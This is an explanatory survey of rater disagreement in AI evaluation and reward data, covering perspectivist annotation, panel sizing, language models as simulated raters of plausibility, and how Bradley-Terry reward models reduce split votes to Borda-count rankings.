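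Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, builds on these predictions. The model learns from the text, each rater's identity and their demographic traits. A user then specifies a jury, and the model predicts how its members would vote. For example, a model that had learned the two rates from the lynching-tree conversation would predict that 45% of a jury of nine White and three Black members would vote "unsafe", but 62% if the numbers were reversed. In a case like this, the user's choice of jury determines the verdict. The result of an ordinary majority vote also depends on who votes, but that is determined by who happened to sign up for the job.

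### Are demographic groups a good proxy for views?

A rater's demographic group often doesn't predict their answer well. In the lynching-tree example, guessing each person's answer from the majority of their racial group would be right for 32 of the 48 Black and White raters, compared with 25 for guessing "unsafe" for everyone. That is better, but a third of the guesses are still wrong. Fleisig and colleagues cite research in which gender, age, education and sexual orientation did little to predict hate speech labels, while people's social media use and their views on online toxicity helped much more.

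Xu and Jurgens warn that a model conditioned on demographics can commit the ecological fallacy of assuming that each member of a group thinks like the group's average. When the model has little data about a group, its predictions may be stereotypes. Developers can avoid part of the problem by modelling individuals and asking raters about things that matter for the task. Fleisig and colleagues still want diverse panels, because people from different backgrounds deserve to be heard even when they usually agree.

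Recording more about raters makes them easier to identify. Homan and colleagues' table of 252 raters lists one person as nonbinary. If a dataset published that detail beside each answer, anyone who knew the person had taken part could look up all their answers. Equal representation may also be unfair to small minorities, whose members must each label more items and may not get a better product in return. Fleisig and colleagues suggest collecting less data per group, using privacy-preserving methods and giving communities control over their data. None of these fully removes the conflict, because the details that help explain a disagreement often also identify the rater.

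### Don't some questions have right answers?

According to *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), strong perspectivism accepts that factual tasks have a ground truth and studies the spread of answers for its own sake only in evaluative tasks. Perspectivism therefore doesn't depend on Aroyo and Welty's claim that "outside mathematics, truth is entirely relative", which is hard to accept for factual matters such as a tram timetable.

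Even factual tasks can benefit from individual labels. Basile and colleagues cite a study of ovarian cancer slides in which agreement on the grade had a kappa of only 0.25. A single label would hide that uncertainty. But the spread of labels measures uncertainty about the answer and doesn't make every answer valid. If 40% of raters wrongly believe that a tram runs at midnight, a reward model trained on the soft label will learn to partly reward a false reply. Fleisig and colleagues therefore ask developers to state in advance which disagreements they will accept. For example, a painting of a bird may reasonably get the label "bird" or "painting", but not "cat".

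### More raters or more items?

A budget for 3,000 ratings could pay for three raters on 1,000 replies or thirty raters on 100. The better split depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose the aim is to estimate how sensible a chatbot's replies are on average, and the same K raters judge all N replies. The variance of the estimate is

(variance between replies) / N + (variance between raters) / K + (remaining variance) / (N × K).

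The budget fixes the number of ratings, N × K, so adding replies shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. If replies have twice the standard deviation of raters, the best split is about 27 raters who each rate 110 replies. If every reply gets new raters, their habits average out across the dataset, and one rater per reply is best. But measuring how much people disagree about a particular reply requires many raters for that reply.

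This helps explain why studies give different advice on how many ratings to collect per item. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) examined how to rank competing systems stably and found that one rating on each of n documents worked better than two ratings on half as many. In *Forest vs Tree* (2026), Pandita, Korn and colleagues looked for the smallest total number of ratings needed to compare models reliably while accounting for disagreement. For every dataset, 1,000 or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

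Those calculations treated ratings of different items as independent, although the same people usually rate many items. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) corrected for this in simulations based on DICES. For comparisons of full answer distributions, the best number of raters per conversation rose from 40 to 100, which leaves ten conversations if there are 1,000 ratings. Ten were enough because the simulations made one model worse by randomly changing 30% of its responses, so the difference could appear in any conversation. Real chatbots may differ only on certain topics, which ten conversations could easily miss.

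Fewer studies address training. Kohli's *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* found that, for judgments of whether one sentence follows from another, about ten raters per item gave most of the improvement in matching the spread of human answers, but models needed 20 to 50 to learn which items were contested. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, for emotion labels on dialogue, the second extra vote on an item improved predictions of the panel less than half as much as the first. In all 15 comparisons, spreading a fixed budget across items worked better than concentrating it on fewer items, and 14 of the differences were statistically significant.

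These results favour using a few raters for most items in reward data and a much larger panel for a sample of them, although none of the studies trained a reward model. *Who and What?* (2026) suggests focusing on sets of items where traits of the text and of the rater interact, which would help groups that can't afford a large panel for every item.

### A plausibility question that needs expertise and local knowledge

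Suppose a new mother tells a chatbot that her mother-in-law in Pune, India, expects her to stay indoors for forty days, and asks whether this is normal. The chatbot replies that many families keep this custom and that she should walk around the house every day to lower her risk of blood clots. Three of five raters find the reply sensible. The other two don't, perhaps because they have never heard of the custom or don't see what walking has to do with blood clots.

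A better design would ask separate questions. The medical claim is either right or wrong, so clinicians should check it under prescriptive instructions. People who know Pune should judge the custom. One or two of them won't be enough, since Madhusudan and colleagues found that five people from the same region of India often failed to agree about everyday customs. People like the chatbot's expected users should rate how much sense the reply makes to them, on a graded scale and under descriptive instructions.

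Clinicians are a poor choice for that last task. Aroyo and Welty found that medical experts were far more likely than other raters to read a relation into a sentence that didn't express it, if they knew the relation to be true. When a sentence said only that a physician had identified "the relationship" between haemophilia and a joint disease, experts marked it as stating that one causes the other. A clinician could likewise fill in the link between walking and blood clots and rate a confusing reply as clear.

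The form should record whether raters know the custom, have medical training or have lived in the region. These details are less sensitive than race or religion and probably more informative, since personal background explained little in Whiting and Watts' study.

If people who know the custom accept the reply and others don't, the developer has to decide whose view should count, but may also be able to improve the reply. Fleisig and colleagues point out that one response can often satisfy raters who want different things. Here, adding a sentence that explains the custom might be enough. At $2 per judgment, a panel of two clinicians, five people from Pune and ten other readers would cost $34, compared with $10 for the original panel, and the clinicians would probably charge more. Few developers would pay that for every reply, but they could pay it for a sample of the replies that mix specialist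 and local knowledge.

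## Can language models stand in for a panel of raters?

The seventeen-person panel for the Pune reply would cost at least $34. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, paid about two cents for twenty GPT-4 ratings of a sentence. Price gaps like this help explain why much reward data now comes from AI judges. An AI judge that picks a winner for every pair does not record a split vote. A developer could instead ask a model how a whole panel would answer.

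Suppose ten people rate the reply about the last tram on a five-point scale. A model could predict their average rating, how widely their ratings spread, or which people give low ratings, such as those who know that the airport has no tram. A model that does one of these well may fail at another. If raters split evenly between 1 and 5, a model that answers 3 every time gets only the average right. A model that predicts five 1s and five 5s gets the average and the spread right but may still assign the ratings to the wrong people.

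### Predicting the average

Amouyal and colleagues used sentences that people had already rated for plausibility from 1 to 7. They gave several models the same scale, with a few examples for each score, and collected twenty ratings per sentence. GPT-4's average ratings correlated strongly with the human averages, but the averages from two random halves of the human panel correlated more strongly with each other.

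| Sentences | GPT-4 and human panel | Two halves of the human panel |
|---|---|---|
| 120 with an embedded question, such as "which eagle the hunter had shot" | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| 491 of many types | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 192 short passives, such as "The knife had been recently sharpened" | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| 50 simple ones, such as "The nurse fetched the patient" | 0.78 | 0.91 |

These correlations were high enough for coarse screening, in which researchers drop every sentence above or below a cutoff. On the embedded questions and the mixed set, GPT-4 could pick out most of the plausible sentences with very few errors. On the short passives, it could pick out about half of the plausible ones, with 80–90% of its choices correct. Picking out implausible sentences was easier.

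Model ratings worked poorly for matching sentences closely on plausibility. Psycholinguists often need two equally plausible sentences, such as one where the nurse fetches the patient and one where she fetches the intern. The researchers looked for a cutoff on the difference between a model's average ratings for the two sentences that would accept the same pairs as a statistical test on human ratings. The best F1 score was 0.55. F1 combines the share of accepted pairs that were well matched with the share of well-matched pairs that were accepted, and a perfect score is 1. Accepting every pair would also score 0.55 if 38% of the pairs were well matched, so the model's ratings may have added almost nothing.

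Amouyal and colleagues conclude that even GPT-4 isn't good enough for this purpose, but they ran the matching test with GPT-3.5, whose ratings had correlated slightly better with human ratings on these sentences. Both models are now old, but the distinction still matters for reward data because two replies to one prompt are often both fairly sensible, so a judge has to detect a small difference.

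Fine-tuning GPT-4 on human ratings didn't reliably help. When the researchers fine-tuned it on three of the sets and tested it on the fourth, the correlation rose slightly for the mixed set but fell for the other three. For the embedded questions, it fell from 0.92 to 0.62. Human ratings of one kind of sentence may therefore be a poor guide to another.

Later studies also support using models to estimate average ratings. *Can GPT replace human raters?* (2025) found high correlations between GPT and human ratings of how familiar, imaginable and comprehensible metaphors were. Most of the GPT familiarity ratings predicted people's response times and brain responses about as well as human ratings did.

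*ChatGPT-simulated sentence plausibility in event contexts, with teens, younger and older adults* (Knoeferle, 2026) compares ratings from a newer model, ChatGPT 5.2, with existing human ratings of plausible and implausible events, such as a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. ChatGPT consistently rated the plausible events higher, but the size of the gap depended on the prompt. People rated plausible events 3.49 points higher on average. In separate chats, ChatGPT's gap was about 3.3 points with one version of the prompt and 1.7 to 2.4 with another. Knoeferle warns that her prompts included a numeric code for each sentence's condition, which may have biased the ratings.

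A model's ratings can correlate weakly with human ratings because the human ratings are unreliable. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), an AI judge's trust scores correlated at only 0.22 with people's average ratings of how trustworthy a text seemed. But there were only two raters, whose averages were 3.53 and 2.75, so their combined average was unreliable.

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) treats agreement among raters as the practical ceiling for an AI judge. For outreach messages, its three raters correlated with one another at 0.28. That ceiling is too low if the judge is compared with the raters' average, because averaging removes some of the noise in individual ratings. A perfect predictor of average opinion could correlate with the average of those three raters at about 0.73. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) more fairly compares how well the judge agrees with the pooled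 human label to how well one rater agrees with the rest of the panel. By this standard, GPT-4-turbo did significantly worse than the human raters on code summaries, even on items where people largely agreed.

### A test of 35 models on common sense

Nguyen and colleagues ran the widest comparison, giving 35 models the same 4,407 statements that 2,046 people had judged in Whiting and Watts' study of common sense. They asked each model whether it agreed with a statement and, in a separate chat, whether most people would agree. A model's consensus score is the share of statements on which its own answer matched the human majority. Its awareness score is the share on which it correctly predicted that majority. The overall score combines the two in the same way as the original study.

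| Family | Models tested | Highest overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B, Mixtral-8x22B, Mistral-Large | 82.3% (Mixtral-8x22B) |
| Qwen2 | 0.5B, 1.5B, 7B, 57B, 72B | 81.1% (72B) |
| GPT | GPT-3.5, two versions of GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 80.6% (GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024) |
| Flan-T5 | Small, Base, Large, XL, XXL | 80.4% (XXL) |
| Falcon | 7B, 40B, 180B | 79.9% (180B) |
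| Gemini and Gemma | Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B | 79.7% (Gemini Pro 1.0) |
| DBRX | DBRX | 76.3% |
| Claude 3 | Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | 75.4% (Opus) |
| LLaMA | LLaMA-2 7B, 13B and 70B; LLaMA-3 8B and 70B | 75.0% (LLaMA-2 7B) |
| OLMo | OLMo-7B | 72.7% |

The median person scored 79.4%. To compare a model with a person, the researchers used only the 50 statements that person had rated. On this basis, 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. Mixtral-8x22B ranked highest, above 64.5% of people, while Claude 3 Opus ranked above only about a third.

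A low score doesn't show that a model lacks common sense, because the consensus half of the score rewards agreement with the majority even when people are closely divided. For example, Claude 3 Opus lost credit for disagreeing with the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up", which split people almost evenly, even though it correctly predicted that most people would agree. People also had a small advantage, since their own votes helped form the majority. When the researchers counted the model's vote too, scores rose by only one or two points and the ranking barely changed.

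Awareness matters more than consensus for a model that replaces a panel. GPT-5 agreed with the human majority on 71.9% of statements but correctly predicted it on 79.6%. A developer who wants to know what people find sensible should therefore ask the model to predict people's judgments rather than give its own. The best model, Mixtral-8x22B, still predicted the wrong majority for 16% of statements, although some of those majorities would probably change with a new panel.

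GPT-5, from August 2025, was the newest model in the study. Much stronger models now exist and may do better, but general ability did not predict these scores well. GPT-5 scored 75.7%, slightly below the much older GPT-3.5 at 76.8%. Across the 24 models that also appear on LMArena, a website where users vote for the better of two chatbots, popularity and common sense were not significantly related. Larger models did score higher within most families, and a tenfold increase in size went with an average gain of 8.6 points. The researchers also told GPT-5 to answer without any explanation or reasoning, which put it at a disadvantage.

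### Predicting the spread

Asking a model the same question twenty times isn't like asking twenty people. In Amouyal and colleagues' study, GPT-4's repeated ratings of a sentence varied far less than human ratings did, even at a setting that makes a model's output more random than usual. The researchers suggest that each answer resembles an average of many people's ratings, because the model learned from text by many authors. If human ratings have variance σ² and each answer averages N of them, the answers will have variance

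σ² / N.

For example, if human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5 and the model's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, N is 9. On this account, repeated sampling can't reveal that raters are split into two groups. If half of people would answer 1 and half would answer 7, the model's answers would cluster around 4, as they would for a sentence that everyone rates near 4.

Nguyen and colleagues tested whether a model's probabilities could represent a population. If a model answered "yes" with 90% probability, they treated this as a population in which 90% of people agree with the statement. They then gave each statement a common-sense score for this population, as Whiting and Watts had done for people. The best models' scores correlated with the human scores at 0.41 to 0.43, GPT-3.5's at 0.33, and the newer GPT-4o's at only 0.13.

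The researchers compare these figures with the correlation of 0.60 between two halves of the human panel. But they scored the models against the whole panel, so the highest correlation a model could reach is actually about 0.87. The best single models explained 17% of the variation in the human scores. All 35 together explained 36%, but only after the researchers used human data to weight them.

Many models gave probabilities near 0 or 1 where people were divided. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training models to follow instructions and please people pushes them towards a single answer. But a model's confidence in an answer differs from the share of people who would give it. A model could correctly estimate that 60% of people agree with a statement and still answer "yes" every time, because "yes" is the majority view.

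*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using models to predict how raters would disagree. One method asked a model what proportion of raters would choose a label. The other asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. The data covered hate speech, emotions and which chatbot reply was more helpful, but not plausibility. The models had between 8 billion and 671 billion parameters.

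The researchers also compared models trained on human preferences through RLHF with models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained to reason at length through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR uses tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code. The table shows how often each method predicted the share of raters more accurately than the alternative. Divided items are those on which the minority made up between a third and a half of raters.

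| Comparison | Wins on randomly chosen items | Wins on divided items |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a proportion, against sampling ten answers | 92.5% | 98.3% |
| RLHF models with written reasoning, against the same models without it | 72% | 70% |
| RLVR models, against RLHF models | 62% | 18% |

Reasoning helped RLHF models, but RLVR models did much worse when people disagreed, and making them think for longer rarely helped. The researchers read 40 cases in which two of the models gave different predictions. The RLVR model usually reasoned as if everyone would apply the guidelines the same way, while the RLHF model took raters' different backgrounds into account. Sampling ten answers was better at predicting the majority label, so a developer who chooses a method for its accuracy on hard labels could end up with the wrong one for soft labels.

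None of the methods was good at recognising a divided panel. On the divided items, the true share is always within 17 percentage points of 50%, so a program that always answered "50%" would never be off by more than 17 points. The best language model's average error on the helpfulness items was 18 points. The models were given no indication that these items had been selected for disagreement, but one that could detect disagreement from the text would have done better.

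Small models that Ni and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of human labels often beat the large ones. For hate speech, the best small model's predictions of how much raters would disagree about each item had a correlation of 0.55 with the actual disagreement, compared with 0.46 for the best large model. For helpfulness, the small models' correlations were almost zero, and the best large model reached only 0.23. The small models had an average error of only 9 to 11 points on the divided helpfulness items, but they may have done this by predicting close to 50% for everything.

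### Plausibility inside the model

A model's internal activity may contain more information about plausibility than its answers do. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied this using sentences about events that were probable, improbable, impossible or inconceivable. For example, chilling a drink with ice is probable, chilling it with snow is improbable, chilling it with fire is impossible, and chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable.

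The researchers recorded a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers, at the full stop of each sentence. For many matched pairs of sentences, they subtracted the numbers for one category from those for the other, then averaged the differences. The average is a direction that separates, for example, improbable events from impossible ones. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified new sentences at least as well as the model's probability for each sentence did, and sometimes much better.

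They then used three of the directions to predict how people would divide over each sentence. They measured each sentence's position along the directions and fitted a logistic regression from those positions to people's answers, leaving out the sentence they wanted to predict. Here are some of the results for Gemma-2-9B, where people had judged whether an event was possible.

| Someone is about to... | People who answered "possible" | Prediction from internal directions | Prediction from sentence probability |
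|---|---|---|---|
| stay awake for 5 hours | 100% | 94% | 59% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 53% | 67% | 63% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 5% | 25% | 60% |
| clean a cloud | 5% | 9% | 57% |

The directions also better predicted how evenly people's answers were spread. People tended to disagree about sentences that fell between two categories. One direction correlated strongly with people's ratings of how probable an event was.

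This is the most direct evidence that models contain information about the spread of plausibility judgments, and it comes from small models, with at most 13 billion parameters. But Lepori and colleagues needed human answers to fit the regression. Their method also finds events on the border between categories, and such events are only one source of disagreement. People may disagree about the tram reply because some of them know the airport, even though nothing in the text places the reply on a border.

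### Reproducing who disagrees

Knoeferle asked ChatGPT to simulate 200 people in each of three age groups. At first the simulated people in each group barely differed from one another, so she asked ChatGPT to regenerate the ratings with more variation to reflect "other likely participant characteristics". The revised ratings look more like a human panel's, but the added variation is there because she asked for it, so it isn't evidence of how much real people differ.

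The simulated age differences are also hard to trust. All the sentences described unusual events, such as a fencer painting a princess. When ChatGPT also received a short description of the event, its simulated 55- to 65-year-olds gave the German sentences an average of 6.47 out of 7 and a different set of English sentences only 2.58. Knoeferle suggests that age might affect plausibility judgments differently in the two languages, and presents the results as hypotheses to test on people. She had no human ratings by age for comparison, so the difference could equally come from the prompts or the model.

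*Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out that most research has tested whether models match the human average. The paper leaves open whether models can capture differences between individuals, and whether it makes sense to use them for this. Models that predict individual raters, such as those used in jury learning, first learn from labels those raters provided.

### What a human sample is still needed for

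The evidence supports using a model to predict average plausibility when a rough answer is enough, such as when a developer wants to remove nonsensical replies from a large dataset. Even then, a small sample of human ratings helps with choosing the model and prompt and with converting the model's scores to the human scale. Amouyal and colleagues suggest collecting human ratings for 10% of the sentences, with a minimum of 15 sentences, but *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends against relying on a model's rating of any item that people haven't also rated.

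People should still decide close comparisons. *Predicting Disagreement with Human Raters in LLM-as-a-Judge Difficulty Assessment* (2026) tries to identify which of a model's ratings people are likely to dispute, so that reviewers can check those first. The paper covers ratings of how difficult English sentences are for learners, but developers could test the same approach on plausibility.

Models can give a first guess about the spread of human ratings, especially if the developer asks what proportion of raters would find an item plausible. To check that guess, the developer needs many people to rate each item in a sample that includes items the model predicts will be uncontroversial. If people rate only the items that the model flags as divisive, the developer won't find the disagreements that the model misses.

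No study here shows that a model can predict which people will disagree about plausibility without first learning from those people's answers. A developer who wants to know whether people in Pune find a reply about a local custom sensible can use a simulated panel to suggest questions, but still needs to ask people from Pune.

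## What does an ordinary reward model learn when raters disagree?

An ordinary reward model gives each response a single score, which can't show that raters were divided, even if the developer recruited suitable raters and trained on all their answers. In theory, training settles the disagreement by the same rule as the Borda count, an 18th-century voting system that can put one response first even though a majority prefers another. In experiments, ordinary reward models scored two responses almost as far apart when raters were split as when they agreed.

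### Reward training as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied "hidden context", which is anything that affects a rater's judgment but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, what they know and how they understood the question. They proved that a reward model trained on such judgments with the Bradley-Terry formula ranks responses by Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another response, averaged over all the other responses.

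For the traveller whose flight lands at midnight, reply A recommends the last tram, reply B recommends the tram with a taxi as a backup, and reply C recommends a taxi. Of 100 people, 51 rank the replies A, B, C. The other 49 don't trust the tram and rank them B, C, A.

A gets 51 votes against B and 51 against C, for a total of 102. B gets 49 against A and all 100 against C, for a total of 149. C gets 49 against A and none against B. The reward model therefore ranks B first, although a majority prefers A to B and A to C. With A's reward fixed at 0, the best-fitting rewards are 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C.

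| Comparison | Actual votes | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 51 to 49 | 33 to 67 |
| A against C | 51 to 49 | 69 to 31 |
| B against C | 100 to 0 | 82 to 18 |

Every individual prediction is wrong by 18 points, but each reply's total is right. For example, the model predicts 33 + 69 = 102 votes for A. The proof depends on this balance. Training stops improving the fit when a small change in any reward no longer reduces the loss, and for response A that happens when

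Σ sigmoid(rA − rX) = Σ (share of people who prefer A to X),

with both sums over every other response X. The right side is A's total vote. Now add ½ to both sides, as if A had also tied with itself. The left side becomes f(rA), where f(r) is the sum of sigmoid(r − rX) over all the responses, including A. This function is the same for every response, and it increases with r. A response with more votes must therefore have a higher reward, and the reverse is also true.

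The mathematician Zermelo found this balance before Bradley and Terry did, according to the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), which gives a shorter version of the proof.

Siththaranjan and colleagues assume a fixed set of responses, unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, and a model that can give each response any score. They also assume that each person picks the response they value more, and chooses at random if they value both equally.

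### Is the compromise the wrong answer?

Many people would call B the fairer choice, because everyone ranks it first or second while 49 people rank A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over narrow majority support, and note the usual criticism that it rewards bland responses. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) calls it counterintuitive that Borda count selects red in a similar case where three of five people like blue best. In the tram example, B comes first as long as fewer than two thirds of people prefer A, so Borda count can override more than a narrow majority.

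The result also depends on which other replies are in the comparison, which is harder to defend. Without C, A beats B by 51 to 49. Putting C back moves B ahead, although nobody prefers C to B. If the developer then adds a clumsier rewording of A, which everyone ranks just below the original, A returns to first place with 202 votes to B's 198, though nobody's opinion of A or B has changed throughout. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often generate many versions of the same answer, so a reward can depend on how many rewordings the developer happened to sample.

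Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 51 people who like A best pretended to prefer C to B, A would win with 102 votes to C's 100 and B's 98. A paid rater rarely knows enough about other people's answers to try this, but an organised group of users giving feedback on a public chatbot might.

### Missing the best average outcome

Votes don't record how strongly people feel. Suppose the 100 people also scored the replies out of 10 for how much sense they make.

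| Reply | Score from the 51 | Score from the 49 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 6.57 |
| B | 3 | 5 | 3.98 |
| C | 2 | 4 | 2.98 |

Most raters now prefer A to each of the other responses, and A has by far the highest average, yet the reward model still ranks B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this can happen with an example in which the best response beats each of the other two by 60% to 40%.

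But the same votes are also consistent with the opposite result. If the 51 gave A, B and C scores of 5, 4 and 3, and the 49 gave them 0, 10 and 5, B would have the highest average, at 6.94 against 2.55 for A. No method that uses only the votes can get both cases right, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone aren't always enough to identify the response with the highest average value.

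Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students. The information slightly annoys the majority but matters a great deal to low-income users. A reward model trained on users' choices learns to favor answers that leave it out.

Graded ratings avoid this problem in principle, because a model trained to predict raters' scores by minimising squared error converges on the average score. But that average is only meaningful if people use the scale in similar ways, and it gives extra influence to anyone with extreme opinions, which Siththaranjan and colleagues warn could be dangerous.

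They also tested their theorem on simulated choices between options worth 0 to 1. Everyone agreed on the value of options below 0.8. Half the people valued each higher option at double its original value and the other half valued it at zero, so its average stayed the same. The model's learned rewards closely followed Borda count, which ranks a contested option with an average value of 0.9 level with an uncontested one worth 0.4.

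### How much of this applies to real training?

Disagreement doesn't always distort the ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that, under mild conditions, the ranking by reward matches the ranking by average value if each rater's judgment is the response's average value plus random error, with the error drawn from the same distribution for every response. So with enough votes, ordinary carelessness may do little harm to the ranking. Disagreement that depends on the response, such as distrust of trams, can distort it.

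*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (2026) shows that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, a response that beats every rival by majority also has the highest Borda count. The tram votes can't follow that model because everyone prefers B to C. A nearly ties with both, so the model implies that B and C nearly tie with each other.

Many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training the reward model, which changes the result. Halpern and colleagues explain that the model then ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats, a method called the Copeland rule. A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first, as the majority prefers. But the labels no longer show that 49 people ranked A last.

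A real reward model can't score each response independently, because it uses the same parameters for all of them. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed text features can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. The proof doesn't show how common such cases are.

The theorem is less informative about data with only two responses per prompt, because Borda count and majority vote then always agree. Comparisons from different prompts can still conflict, because a reward model tends to score similar responses alike. For instance, if most raters prefer long answers, the model may score the long answer much higher even on prompts where raters disagreed about length. The theorem doesn't prove that this happens, so experiments are needed to test it.

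### Split votes in two preference datasets

The most detailed experiments are in *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by a different team from the one that designed the five-point plausibility scale. The researchers obtained individual votes from two datasets, neither of which measures plausibility. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of responses and marked one response as slightly or significantly better, or the two as tied. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five raters scored the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

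They counted a pair as diverging if raters favoured different responses and at least one of them had a significant preference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the panels differ in size and a single dissenter can make a pair count as diverging. In 11% of pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2, raters had significant preferences in both directions.

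The original public version of HelpSteer2 contained fewer splits between raters because NVIDIA had removed the pairs with high disagreement. *Whose Gold?* (2026) later measured agreement in MultiPref, where two crowdworkers and two experts rated each pair. Both groups were internally unanimous on only 27.6% of pairs.

Zhang and colleagues read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and sorted the causes into ten types in four classes. Three of them then independently labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.68 for MultiPref and 0.62 for HelpSteer2. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

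| Class | What raters disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | An underspecified prompt, where each response fits a different valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity: how much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format: paragraphs, lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity: how much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
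| Refusals | Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Refusing because the model can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes, made-up facts or broken output in a response | 14% | 24% |

The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual preferences rather than raters' errors. The table is good evidence that raters often had something real to disagree about, but it can't show how many splits came from carelessness. The "errors" in the last row are in the responses, and no row covers raters who weren't paying attention or had no opinion. The researchers also inferred the causes of disagreement from the text. Two responses nearly always differ in length or format, so a reader looking for a reason can usually find one, even if the dissenting rater clicked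 at random. Repeating items, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend, would help separate real preferences from careless or arbitrary choices.

### Which causes concern plausibility?

Few of the ten causes have much to do with whether a response makes sense. A rater can find a long answer and a short one equally sensible and still prefer one of them. The same is true of lists, poems and most refusals.

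Underspecified prompts can lead raters to judge plausibility differently because they understand the request differently. One prompt in HelpSteer2 asks the chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. In one response, the chatbot describes itself as robust and scalable. In the other, it displays a database's command prompt and asks, "Now what?" Raters who expected a simulation could find the first response irrelevant, and those who expected a description could find the second one baffling.

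Errors that some raters miss are the other close match. In another HelpSteer2 example, the user asks about an algorithm from number theory, and one response offers the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which finds prime numbers but doesn't do what the user wants. The answer may seem sensible to someone who only recognises the name. Complexity is a weaker match, since an explanation of quantum mechanics can make sense to a physicist but not to a beginner.

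Underspecified prompts and errors would together account for at most 34% of the splits in MultiPref and 46% in HelpSteer2, even if no pair involved both. The rates of disagreement in these datasets are therefore a poor guide to how often raters would split over plausibility. How reward models treat a split vote is more likely to carry over to plausibility judgments, because the training method is the same whatever question the raters answered.

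### Reward gaps on split votes

Zhang and colleagues trained reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, and tested them on 500 held-out pairs. They trained some models on one combined label per pair and others on every individual vote. They used the Bradley-Terry formula for most models, but for HelpSteer2 they also trained models to predict each response's score directly.

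The table shows the average gap between the two predicted scores for the score-predicting model trained on combined labels.

| HelpSteer2 pairs | Average gap |
|---|---|
| No rater opposed the majority's choice | 1.57 |
| Raters split, with significant preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
| All diverging pairs | 1.22 |
| Most raters called it a tie | 0.86 |

The model's score gap between the two responses was 85% as large in the most strongly contested pairs as in pairs where raters agreed. Some gap is reasonable, since a panel that splits three to one does lean towards one response. But the gap was larger for pairs with significant preferences on both sides than for diverging pairs in general, and one would expect the opposite if it reflected disagreement.

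Training on every vote didn't solve the problem, because it lowered the Bradley-Terry model's confidence across the board rather than on contested pairs in particular. Average confidence fell from 66% to 58% on ties, but it also fell from 79% to 67% on agreed MultiPref pairs.

The researchers then tested whether a small reward gap could be used to detect split votes. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen strongly split pair as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed pair. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

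| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, combined labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Score prediction, combined labels | – | – | 66.9% | 0.488 |
| Score prediction, every vote | – | – | 67.5% | 0.481 |
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 65.1% | 0.494 | – | – |
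| Nemotron, 70 billion parameters | 63.8% | 0.400 | – | – |

No ordinary reward model did better than chance. The last two were among the best available at the time, so the failure wasn't limited to small models. A test set of 500 MultiPref pairs would contain only about 55 strongly split ones, so most of the scores are too close to 0.5 to suggest that the models did worse than chance. Nemotron's 0.400, which means it gave the split pair the larger gap about 60% of the time, is harder to attribute to chance.

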